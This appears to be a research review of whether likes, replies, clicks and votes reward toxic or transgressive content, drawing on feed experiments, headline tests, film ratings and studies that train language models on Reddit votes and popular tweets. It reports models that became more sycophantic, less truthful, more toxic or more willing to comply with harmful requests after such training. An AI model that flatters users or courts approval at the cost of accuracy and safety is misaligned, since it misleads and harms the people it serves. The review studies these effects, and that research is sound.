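Hiding toxic posts also reduced the average toxicity of users' own posts and comments, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Ranking can therefore affect training data from social media both by making some posts more popular and by changing the tone of what people write.

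To find out why toxic posts hold people's attention, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Some saw more toxic posts than others, and everyone could open the comments underneath. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open them, a relative increase of 18%. Opening the comments took time and earned them no money, so curiosity seems the most likely reason.

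The survey also separated hate from swearing, which most studies group together as toxicity. People found a hateful post without swearing less entertaining than a similar inoffensive post, but they found a post with swearing and no hate more entertaining. They also seemed to want more money to read posts like the hateful one again, while swearing made no real difference to the amount. The higher entertainment rating for swearing fits the benign violation account of humour, since swearing breaks a norm without an obvious victim. The results suggest that crowd approval could push a model toward bad language and away from hatred, even though both would raise a toxicity score.

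### Removing personalization

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2024) reports an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Switching off personalized ranking cut exposure to toxic posts by 27% and use of the platform by 35%.

People who use a platform a third less will see fewer posts of every kind, so the drop in toxic exposure does not measure how much toxicity personalization adds. Because use fell by more than toxic exposure did, the toxic share of what people saw probably did not fall. The experiment is good evidence that personalized ranking keeps people on a platform and so exposes them to more toxic posts, but it is much weaker evidence that the ranking favours toxic posts over others.

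*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news across seven social media platforms* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) found that links to lower-quality news sites drew more engagement per post on all seven platforms. Quality here means the reliability of the site, which is separate from how civil its content is. An invented story about a miracle cure can be polite, so the finding belongs with the evidence on falsehood.

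### Experiments in which hostility earned nothing extra

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found much less evidence that hostility increases engagement. They studied 1,256 users of X in the summer of 2024, during the American election campaign. A language model scored the political posts in each person's feed for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as dislike of the other party's supporters or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. After three days of recording, a browser extension re-ordered the feeds for a week. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, and another saw 23% more.

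Showing people fewer hostile posts lowered their reported anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more raised it by about 5 points. Yet the researchers detected no significant change in likes, reposts, replies, visits or time spent. In a direct comparison, hostile political posts also got no more engagement than milder ones.

The lack of a significant change doesn't rule out a real effect. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in their comparison group. People whose feeds had more hostile posts liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48%. Both differences suggest that hostile posts attract likes. But if hostile posts accounted for the full differences, people would have liked them at around three or more times the usual rate, which is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison. Chance is a better explanation. The Decoder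 reports that in an experiment of this design, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X, so a small effect on time remains possible.

Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts as a group got more engagement than other posts, which allows hostility to spread even if nobody rewards it. Before the researchers changed anything, 32% of the posts that participants saw were political, and a third of those were hostile, so about 11% of the feed was hostile. If an algorithm raised the political share to 50% because politics gets more reactions, the hostile share would rise to about 17%, even if hostility had no effect on which political posts the algorithm chose. Training a model on likes could similarly make its output more hostile if it learns to write about subjects on which people are often rude.

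That can't fully explain the Twitter audit's results, because Milli and colleagues found more anger and hostility within political tweets. The two studies were more than a year apart, the platform's code and its owners' priorities had changed in between, and the studies measured hostility differently. Twitter's algorithm also used far more signals than the few Piccardi and colleagues could observe, and a heavy weight on replies could raise the ranking of hostile posts that earn no extra likes.

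*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest of the browser-extension experiments, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. The extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, and participants got either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts that a classifier rated high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of the two also demoted insults and moral outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, posts that break political stereotypes, or political posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

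Averaged over all five alternatives, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The fall on Facebook agrees with the toxicity-hiding experiment. The rise on X suggests that a less divisive feed need not be less absorbing. But it doesn't show that insults drive people away, because four of the five alternatives did not demote posts for being toxic, and people may have stayed for the material that the extension added or promoted.

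Participants with the altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. If people disliked divisive posts but clicked on them against their better judgement, the altered feeds should have improved their experience. Some may have missed the arguments, or the replacement posts may have been dull.

### Downvotes

None of these experiments isolates the effect of downvotes, which should do more than any other signal to hold back hostile posts. Stray and colleagues included Reddit, which has downvotes, but their result there concerns time spent. The removed Reddit comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected show what moderators will not tolerate, which may differ from what readers downvote.

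The case for downvotes therefore still rests mostly on arithmetic, which works only if enough of the people who dislike a post vote. Voters may also downvote opinions they disagree with, even when they are politely expressed. A model trained on such votes would learn to avoid dissent, and could still insult outsiders without being penalized.

### Which signals favour hostility

The strongest evidence that engagement rewards toxic posts is for clicks to open the comments, because two experiments with different designs both suggest this effect. Replies probably reward provocation too, although the direct evidence comes from a small number of replies and concerns clashing values. Viewing time modestly favours toxic posts on Facebook and YouTube. On X, the results for viewing time range from no clear change to a small change in the opposite direction.

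There is no good evidence that likes generally reward hostility. Removing toxic posts left likes and other public reactions roughly unchanged, and hostile political posts did no better than mild ones. Likes don't clearly punish hostility either, so a developer can't rely on them to remove it. Reposts match people's values even better than likes do, but an attack on a shared enemy can match those values very well.

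These findings support the prediction that the outcome depends on which reactions a developer counts. A chatbot rewarded for keeping a conversation going somewhat resembles a feed that rewards replies, since an annoyed user who objects also continues the conversation. A chatbot rewarded for hearts is closer to a feed ranked by likes, except that nobody else sees the heart. If people hold back from liking toxic posts because others are watching, they may be more willing to give a heart to a toxic joke in a private chat.

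## How newsrooms, film studios and posters adapt to audience figures

Audience figures also reach the people who make the content. An editor who sees which headline drew the most clicks can write more like it, and so can someone whose angriest post got the most likes. Training changes a model in much the same way, but people also care about things like their reputation, their politics or the opinion of critics. Their behaviour can show how audience figures influence content, but it may understate how far a model would go.

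### Headlines

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, used a process similar to best-of-n selection with human writers. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and compared the clicks.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so differences in clicks came from the wording. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to a typical click rate of about 1.4%, so one more negative word brought in roughly three extra clicks per 10,000 people.

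The researchers also counted words linked to particular emotions. These are the changes in the odds of a click when such words became more common by one standard deviation:

| Emotion | Change in odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Anger | no clear effect |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |

Robertson and colleagues predicted that anger and fear would both attract clicks. The result for anger is inconclusive, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. Moral words lowered the click rate and weakened the effect of negative words. An exploratory analysis found more clicks for some combinations of emotions, including outrage, but it covered 24 combinations, so a few could have stood out by chance.

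This is good evidence that negative headlines get more clicks, but not that transgressive ones do. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which break no norm. Some headlines were shocking, including one about imagining being raped at work. In one test, 0.92% of people clicked on it, compared with 0.21% for a headline that appealed to their support for the troops. But a news story about rape isn't transgressive, and the two headlines differ in much more than tone.

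Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger may matter more for public sharing than for private clicking. If so, a newsroom that tracked shares would learn to write angrier headlines than one that tracked clicks. The experiment that hid toxic posts seems to suggest the opposite, since hiding them reduced private clicks but barely changed public reactions. Both results could be true if people like to be seen condemning an opponent but not enjoying an insult.

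*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023) also found that negative emotion words increase clicks. Both teams used the same archive of tests. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reports that 22% of the tests may not have assigned visitors to headlines at random. The likely cause was a caching service that kept showing everyone the same headline until its stored copy expired. Both teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results.

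These findings don't show how much Upworthy's editors changed their writing. Their headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, even though negative words earned more clicks. The site presented itself as a source of positive news, so its editors may have followed the figures less closely. Click rates fell over the years, and Robertson and colleagues suspect that readers tired of the style. A model trained on old clicks could therefore learn a style that no longer attracts clicks as well.

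### Films

Films are the main counter-example to the idea that wide audiences reward edgier material. The American film industry rates most releases G, PG, PG-13 or R, from mildest to strongest, and people under 17 need an adult with them to see an R-rated film.

De Vany and Walls (2002), in *Does Hollywood Make Too Many R-Rated Movies?*, compared the budgets, revenues, returns and profits of films with each rating. A few hits earn so much that an average depends heavily on whether the sample includes one. They found that outcomes varied too widely for a standard deviation to describe, so they estimated the full distribution of outcomes for each rating. This allows a comparison by stochastic dominance, in which one type of film dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of passing every profit level and a better chance of passing some.

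They concluded that studios could lower their risk of big losses and raise their chance of big gains by moving money from R-rated films to milder ones. Deseret News' *R-rated movies called bad business*, a 2000 press report on De Vany's research, reports that R-rated films were less than half as likely as PG films to take in $25 million in the United States, yet made up more than half of the previous decade's releases.

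In the earlier joke example, edgy material scored lower on average but still produced the biggest hits. Among films, those with milder ratings were also more likely to become big hits, so a studio that copied only its greatest successes would have been pushed toward milder films.

Milder films did not always do better, though. In a preliminary draft, *Does Sex Sell?*, Switzer and Lang (2008) divided each rating's share of box office revenue by its share of releases from 1993 to 2003. A ratio above 1 means that films with that rating earned more than their share.

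| Rating | Revenue share divided by release share |
|---|---|
| G | 1.33 |
| PG | 1.06 |
| PG-13 | 1.25 |
| R | 0.75 |

Goff, Wilson and Zimmer (2015), in *Why do Movie Studios Produce R-rated Films?*, found that among 1,784 films released from 2000 to 2014, R-rated films earned about a quarter less than others with similar budgets, genres and release months. That gap would reveal little about taste if it arose simply because teenagers can't easily get in. To isolate the rating's effect, the researchers used the presence of sex or nudity, which they treated as changing a film's rating without otherwise changing its revenue. With this method, the effect of an R rating was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that audiences were avoiding other traits of R-rated films, such as their tone.

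That conclusion is shaky. The margin of error is so wide that an R rating could halve a film's revenue or raise it by more than half. The method also assumes that sex and nudity don't attract or repel audiences directly, which is part of what we want to find out. Switzer and Lang found that sexual content increased ticket sales to adults and students.

Their study is more useful for separating kinds of content because it uses scores from Kids-in-Mind, a parents' guide that rates each film from 0 to 10 for sex, violence and profanity. The combined score had no significant effect on revenue, but violence raised revenue and profanity lowered it, especially abroad. Ravid and Basuroy (2003), in *Managerial Objectives, the R-Rating Puzzle and the Production of Violent Films*, also found that violent films brought in more revenue, particularly abroad, but no better returns on the money invested.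 According to Switzer and Lang, Ravid and Basuroy also found that R-rated films were less likely to lose money, which conflicts with De Vany and Walls's findings on the risk of losses.

Violence in an action film usually doesn't violate the norms of the people who paid to see it, so these results suggest that audiences pay for excitement more than for transgression. People also buy tickets before they see the film, so revenue is closer to a measure of engagement than of approval. The finding on profanity conflicts with the survey experiment where swearing made social media posts more entertaining. Swearing that amuses people in a short post may put off a family choosing a film, and it may not translate well.

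From 1993 to 2007, the average film's combined score for sex, violence and profanity rose by about a quarter of a point a year, out of a possible 30. By the end of that period, the average PG-13 film had as much sexual content as the average R-rated film had at the start. PG films fell from 26% of releases to 15%, while PG-13 films rose from 30% to 40%. Studios may have been responding to revenue, since PG-13 films earned a disproportionately large share of it and violent films sold well. But Switzer and Lang did not test the cause, and looser social norms could also explain the change.

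Studios also had reasons to make R-rated films that earned less at home. Switzer and Lang found that R and PG-13 films sold much better abroad, where total box office revenue was 78% higher than in the United States by 2007. De Vany and Walls suggest that stars took edgy roles for prestige, and that their involvement made studios too optimistic. Goff and colleagues found that R-rated films got better reviews even after accounting for other differences. Rewarding a model for critics' reviews might therefore make its scripts edgier than rewarding it for ticket sales.

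### Posts that earn likes

Film studios wait months for their figures, but someone who posts on social media sees likes within minutes. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares for outrage lead people to express more of it, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Half the users had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The rest had tweeted about United Airlines after staff forcibly removed a passenger from a plane, and were less politically engaged on average.

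Brady and colleagues used a classifier to label each tweet as outraged or not. They then compared each person's outrage each day with the likes and shares their outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how much the person tweeted, their follower count, their outrage over the past week and the popularity of their other tweets. When feedback for outrage doubled, for example from 5 likes and shares per tweet to 10, people expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day, or about one extra outraged tweet for every 40.

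The effect was weaker for people with a longer history on Twitter, who may already have learned what their followers like, and in politically extreme networks, where outrage was more common. Likes for negative tweets in general had a smaller effect among the politically engaged users and none among the others, so people were responding to something more specific than approval for negativity.

The classifier counts anger, disgust or contempt at a moral violation as outrage if it comes with blame or a wish to punish. This includes outrage at opposing groups, which is transgressive as defined here, but also complaints about an airline's treatment of a passenger, which most people would find reasonable. The study therefore shows that feedback can increase outrage, but not how much of that outrage is transgressive.

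Tweet histories can't establish cause, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network. One group saw nine outraged tweets among the 12, and the other saw none. Participants then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more and more often.

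The second experiment is more informative about what people will learn from likes, and it shows that they can learn restraint as well as outrage. Outraged tweets earned more likes in the outraged network, and neutral tweets earned more in the neutral one. Participants in the neutral network learned to post neutral tweets, and their choices shifted faster than the other group's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because about five in six participants in the outraged network chose outrage on their first turn, after only seeing what others posted, and so had less room to change.

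Research on hate speech gives a less consistent picture. In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) studied more than 110 million messages on Parler, a lightly moderated social network used mainly by American conservatives. They counted a message as hateful if it contained any of 1,598 slurs and similar terms. They checked whether people who got more upvotes than usual for hateful messages went on to write more of them.

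| Period after the upvotes | Hate in posts | Hate in comments |
|---|---|---|
| Next message | less | slightly less |
| Next week | more | more |
| Next month | no clear change | no clear change |
| Next three months | no clear change | less |
| Next six months | no clear change | less |

Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people often write their next message before the upvotes arrive, which would make the weekly result a better test of learning. But a lasting habit should also show up over months, and no such effect appears. The effects are tiny, and the word list is a rough measure. When a language model rated a sample of messages from 1 (no hate) to 6 (calls for violence), those containing a listed term averaged only 2.4.

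Results from other sites differ too. Markowitz and Taylor cite a study of Gab, another lightly moderated network, which found no significant link between likes on hateful posts and the toxicity of the same person's later posts. Research on X found that both likes and agreeing replies led to more hate. A study of 1.2 million tweets by members of the US government found that uncivil tweets got more likes than civil ones and that politicians then became more uncivil. By contrast, in the feed experiment on X, hostile political posts got no extra engagement. Politicians' followers may include unusually many supporters who enjoy attacks on the other side, which could explain the difference.

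Parler also provides some evidence about downvotes, which users could give to comments but not to posts. Over periods of a week to three months, upvotes on hateful comments did less to encourage further hate when those comments had also drawn more downvotes. But when each person's comments were compared with their own other comments, upvotes did more to encourage hate in the very next comment when there were also more downvotes. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) treats likes as rewards in a mathematical model of posting and suggests that downvotes could act as punishments. It also notes that downvotes may provoke retaliation. A developer who subtracts downvotes from a model's reward doesn't have to worry about that.

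### AI-made videos and payment for views

Image and video generators let account owners try many more variations than they could make by hand. Like the owner of the joke account described earlier, they can reuse the prompts that do best without retraining the model. Other people can copy a successful formula without repeating the trials. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, reported that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images, which they had learned to make from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on the messaging app Telegram.

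Some of the formulas that spread are plainly transgressive. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop* (2025) documents racist and antisemitic TikTok videos with millions of views, apparently made with Google's Veo 3. Some portrayed Black people as monkeys or criminals, and other AI videos showed cars running over protesters. *Racist videos made with AI are going viral on TikTok* (Roth, 2025) reports that one of the racist videos had 14.2 million views.

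The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public record of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. One entry, *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes* (2026), describes cartoons about fruit and vegetables that reached millions of people and earned money for their creators. Another, *AI-Generated Videos Used to Spread Racist Narratives in Europe* (2025), describes far-right figures whose videos also drew millions of views. These figures were spreading a political message and might have done so even with a smaller audience.

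These cases prove that transgressive AI videos can become very popular, but not that they get more views than other videos. Reporters notice the racist video with 14 million views and never see the ones that almost nobody watched. To find out whether racism increases views, researchers would need to compare all the racist videos that such accounts post with all their other videos.

Other successful formulas rely on falsehood without being especially rude. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) describes thousands of patriotic clips of American soldiers who don't exist. The clips seem more likely to flatter their audience than to shock it. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) reports huge audiences for invented stories about the collapse of states that vote Democratic. These stories may also feed contempt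 for political opponents, which would make them somewhat rude as well as false.

The available figures on scale cover AI "slop", meaning low-quality AI content made to attract views, with no separate count of transgressive content. The best known come from Kapwing, a video-editing company. Dömös (2026), in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Hungarian for "YouTube begins to punish worthless AI videos"), reports that Kapwing surveyed 15,000 leading YouTube channels and found 278 that published only AI videos. Together these channels had more than 63 billion views, and Kapwing estimated their income at about $117 million a year, or some $420,000 per channel. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, reports that when Kapwing later opened a new TikTok account, 59% of the recommended videos were slop, about three times the rate on YouTube.

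Account owners have a strong financial reason to make whatever gets views, whether that is a racist cartoon or a heroic soldier. Platforms can change that incentive. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube closed 16 AI channels with 4.7 billion views between them and began testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. YouTube still allows AI videos but refuses to pay some of the people who make them, as McClure (2026) explains in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*. This should discourage people who post for money, but it gives political accounts much less reason to stop, because they want the views themselves.

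## Language models trained on real likes and upvotes

Human posters are only a rough stand-in for a language model. A proper test would reward a model during training for winning votes from a real crowd, and measure its transgressive output before and after. Scott and Roberts (2026) come closest in *KARMA*, although they removed explicit material from their data first. Other researchers have either trained a model on popular text or measured rudeness, but not both.

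### Rewarding replies that Reddit voters would like

Scott and Roberts started with about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit forums. They trained a small reward model to predict which comments voters had liked. ("Karma" is Reddit's name for the points that people earn from votes.)

Raw scores depend heavily on the size of a forum, so Scott and Roberts compared each comment's score with that of the comment it answered. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent's, so a reply to a comment with 200 points needed 80. The rule is lenient in quiet threads because Reddit gives every new comment one point. A reply to a comment with 2 points qualifies even if nobody votes on it.

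Because Reddit's scores subtract downvotes, this signal should work against divisive replies.

The reward model's input included the post, the parent comment and some competing replies, but not the forum's name, the author or the time. It classified 71% of new comments correctly. Scott and Roberts then used it to train six language models by reinforcement learning, in two versions. The models answered prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations in one version and replied to Reddit threads in the other, with the same reward model in both.

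To measure toxicity, they used RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings that a model has to continue. This table gives each model's toxicity score before training and how much each version of the training changed it:

| Model | Score before training | Change with chat prompts | Change with Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | −0.017 | +0.012 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | −0.030 | +0.010 |
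| LLaMA-8B | 0.069 | +0.001 | +0.024 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | −0.034 | −0.067 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | −0.018 | −0.034 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | −0.039 | −0.021 |

With chat prompts, toxicity fell in five of the six models and hardly changed in the other. With Reddit threads, it fell in all three Pythia models and rose in the other three.

Scott and Roberts blame direct exposure to Reddit's hostile content for the worse results. But during reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies for the reward model to score, rather than copying the threads. A more specific explanation is that a high-scoring reply to a heated argument tends to be sharper than a high-scoring reply to a request for a recipe. Either way, training with the same reward model made both Falcon models milder with one set of prompts and ruder with the other. The effect of training on votes therefore depends on the training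 prompts as well as the voters.

The training was also fairly gentle. The reward was a probability, so it had to fall between 0 and 1, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.5. Even at the theoretical optimum for these settings, training could raise a rare kind of reply from 1% of the output to about 7% at most.

The results for sycophancy are just as uneven. Falcon-1B's sycophancy score fell from 0.48 to 0.38 with chat prompts and to 0.18 with Reddit threads, and Falcon-7B followed the same pattern. With Reddit threads, these two models became less sycophantic and more toxic, as one would expect if voters in those threads reward sharp disagreement. LLaMA-8B became more sycophantic and more toxic. The Pythia models scored close to zero on sycophancy throughout.

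Scott and Roberts also tested whether the models found stereotyped sentences more probable than matching sentences that contradict the stereotype. With chat prompts, this bias fell overall in all six models, but racial bias did not follow this trend. Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model was responsible. If they are right, a model can pick up prejudice from votes even when the prompts are harmless.

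### Telling the reward model which forum it is in

Votes depend on the forum and the time of day, so Scott and Roberts built another reward model that used this information. It predicted votes about 3 to 4% better. They used it to train two of the language models and compared the results with those from chat prompts.

Falcon-1B's toxicity rose from 0.058 before training to 0.100, compared with 0.041 with the original reward model, and its sycophancy rose from 0.48 to 0.59. Scott and Roberts suggest that because the forum and the time predict votes well whatever a comment says, the reward model can rely on them and learn less about the words. Optimizing for a reward model that is a poor guide to wording could then change the language model's tone in almost any direction. This may be a better explanation than the alternative, which is that a reward model given the forum learns to reward whatever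 abuse the regulars enjoy.

The paper reports that toxicity in the other model, Pythia-1B, fell from 0.071 to −0.018. Ordinary toxicity scores can't be negative, so the second figure is probably an error or on a different scale. The evidence that forum names make a model more toxic therefore comes from one small model.

### Did truthfulness always fall?

The abstract of *KARMA* states that training on votes made the models less factual in every condition. Scott and Roberts measured this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Their own results contradict the abstract (scores closer to zero are better):

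| Model | Before training | Trained on chat prompts | Trained on Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Truthfulness fell in all six models with chat prompts. With Reddit threads, it fell in three models but rose in the three Pythia models, in two of them by a large amount. The chat results still support the more limited claim that rewarding upvotes can make a model repeat falsehoods. Forgetting is unlikely to have caused the drop, because scores on a broad multiple-choice exam fell by no more than 0.01 with chat prompts.

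The Pythia improvements look odd because Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B ended at −5.435 and −5.436, although one is about 14 times the size of the other. These two models also had the largest falls in toxicity with Reddit threads. Perhaps training pushed both into the same narrow behaviour, such as giving very short replies, which are less likely to contain insults or errors. Scott and Roberts print no sample replies that could confirm this. If so, some of the falls in toxicity with Reddit threads are an artefact, and the rises in the Falcon and LLaMA models deserve more weight.

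The filter on explicit content also kept the reward model from learning whether voters like explicit jokes, so the results can't show whether training on votes causes a drift toward sexual content. The language models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and may have learned little about what makes people laugh. Scott and Roberts report significant gains on a test of recognizing humour, but every score stayed between 0.49 and 0.54. If half the test items were jokes, guessing would score about 0.5.

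### Training on popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate popular tweets from 2021 to 2023, without using a reward model. "Brain rot" is slang for the supposed effect of trivial online content on people.

The researchers classed tweets as "junk" if they had fewer than 30 tokens, or word fragments, and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The comparison tweets had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. The researchers trained separate copies of four chat models on about 1.2 million tokens of junk tweets, comparison tweets or a mixture of the two. They then briefly trained every copy to follow instructions, along with a copy not trained on tweets. The popularity count measures engagement because it includes replies and quotes, some of which may have been hostile.

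These are the results for Llama 3 8B, on scales from 0 to 100:

| | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets (0% junk) | Short, popular tweets (100% junk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Harmful compliance (HH-RLHF) | 57.2 | 63.4 | 70.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

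None of these rows measures transgressive content, including the startling psychopathy scores. For the compliance rows, another language model rated how risky the answers to harmful requests were, so a polite, accurate guide to committing a crime would get a high score. The personality rows come from a multiple-choice test about what to do in various situations. A model that picks the callous option may be more likely to insult people, but the test doesn't measure whether it does.

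Much of the change also came from training on tweets at all. Psychopathy rose by 37.5 points after training on tweets that nobody had reacted to, and was another 36 points higher with short, popular ones. For Llama 3 8B's harmful compliance, Xing and colleagues tried several other kinds of text:

| Text used for further training | Harmful compliance (AdvBench) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored tweets | 68.0 |
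| Ordinary web pages | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 |
| Tweets that GPT-4o-mini judged high-quality | 83.8 |
| Tweets that GPT-4o-mini judged to be junk | 84.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 88.8 |

Random tweets produced about four fifths of the increase that short, popular tweets did. Thoughtful tweets did almost as much harm as clickbait and conspiracy theories. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training weakened a model's refusals even when the data was harmless. That effect probably explains a good part of these results.

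To separate popularity from length, they selected tweets by one property at a time:

| Tweets selected by | Comparison tweets | Junk tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 61.2 | 89.8 | 28.6 |
| Popularity only | 64.8 | 71.2 | 6.4 |
| Both | 68.0 | 88.8 | 20.8 |

Training on short tweets made the model much more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training on popular tweets made it only slightly more so. Popularity hurt reasoning more than length did. Selecting by popularity alone lowered accuracy on science questions from 70.7% to 54.1%, while selecting by length alone lowered it from 75.2% to 65.2%. The researchers did not repeat the personality test for these selections, so brevity alone might account for the increase in psychopathy.

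The other three models don't show anything like Llama's transformation:

| Psychopathy score | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Qwen3 4B scored far lower after training on popular tweets than it did without any tweets. Even Llama's score did not rise steadily with the share of junk, going from 39.7 with no junk to 29.4 with 50% and 74.1 with 80%. This erratic result may reflect a peculiarity of one model more than an effect of popularity.

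Xing and colleagues' most direct evidence on transgression comes from classifiers they ran on 5,000 tweets from each set. Average toxicity was 0.052 for the short, popular tweets and 0.031 for the long, ignored ones, while anger was 0.016 and 0.003. The popular tweets were somewhat ruder, though mostly mild, but they were also shorter. A model that imitates them would probably become a little ruder too, but Xing and colleagues did not measure the toxicity of their models' output.

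### Comments that earn likes

Likes on comments are closer to pure approval. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million comments on climate videos. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the most-liked 10% of emotional comments and another on emotional comments chosen at random.

Dong and colleagues estimated how many likes each model's comments would get on YouTube by using the likes on the most similar real comment, rather than posting the comments. The model trained on well-liked comments got 7.25 predicted likes per comment, and the other got 2.20. The size of the gain is uncertain, because averaging the likes on the two most similar comments gave 4.88 and 2.07. The first model's comments also resembled real ones less closely, which makes its estimates less reliable. But its estimate stayed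 well above the other model's however many comments they averaged.

They then trained models to take a position on climate change:

| Model trained on | Predicted likes (nearest comment) | Predicted likes (average of five) | Predicted replies (average of five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that accept climate change | 3.23 | 3.30 | 0.47 |
| Comments that deny it | 1.91 | 2.48 | 0.56 |
| Extreme denial | 2.37 | 2.83 | 0.49 |

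Climate denial is false, but most of it breaks no taboo, so this comparison concerns accuracy. In this audience, accurate comments drew more likes but had no such advantage in replies. Denial drew slightly more predicted replies than acceptance when the prediction averaged five comments, and slightly fewer when it used only the nearest one. These small differences are consistent with the finding on X that likes matched people's values better than replies did.

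Extreme denial got more predicted likes than ordinary denial, no matter how many comments the researchers averaged. Dong and colleagues suggest that extreme denial was more engaging because it was more detailed and rhetorically intense. A model trained to please people who already share a false belief might therefore become more extreme, even though the wider audience prefers the truth.

They also found that emotional comments were more likely to get likes, while informative ones drew more replies. Videos that appealed to morality got about 2% more likes, but the labels do not distinguish angry moral appeals, such as attacks on polluters, from gentle ones, such as pleas for the rainforest.

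*PopALM* (2024) is now mainly of historical interest. Yu and colleagues described it as the first attempt to align text generation with popularity on social media. People with a background in language technology rated replies to 100 Weibo posts on a scale of 1 to 5. Training on likes raised the ratings for likely popularity from 1.75 to 2.89 and for specific opinions from 1.70 to 3.14, but lowered the rating for informativeness from 2.12 to 1.91.

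One of the posts was about a volunteer who had leaked exam questions. The untrained model summarized the story. Standard reinforcement learning produced a comment dismissing the affair as pointless, and the full method produced one demanding better training and fair exams. The likes seem to have made the model more opinionated without making it offensive. However, Yu and colleagues did not measure toxicity. Weibo also removes comments that users report, so some of the worst ones were probably deleted before the researchers collected their data.

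More recent work has broadened the idea but has not filled that gap. For *HotComment*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.4 million comments from three Chinese platforms, each paired with its article or video. They count a comment as popular if it is among the 15 most-liked and has either more than 2,000 likes or more than 10% of the top comment's total. Their system finds popular comments on similar material, identifies the dominant style, writes several comments in that style and keeps the one that fits best.

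Wu and colleagues score the results for qualities such as wit, originality and emotional force, as well as predicted popularity and the reactions of a simulated audience. None of these scores measures rudeness. If the regulars in a comment section enjoy abuse, a system built this way could learn to write it and score highly.

### Learning length instead of tone

A model that predicts which comments are popular may be learning their typical length rather than readers' taste. Dong and colleagues trained a Portuguese language model to pick the more popular of two comments. It was right 88% of the time on random pairs, but only 49% of the time when the comments had similar lengths, which is no better than guessing. Another model was right on 75% of such pairs, so the text contains clues other than length. But a developer who used the first model as a reward might teach a language model little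 more than how long popular comments are.

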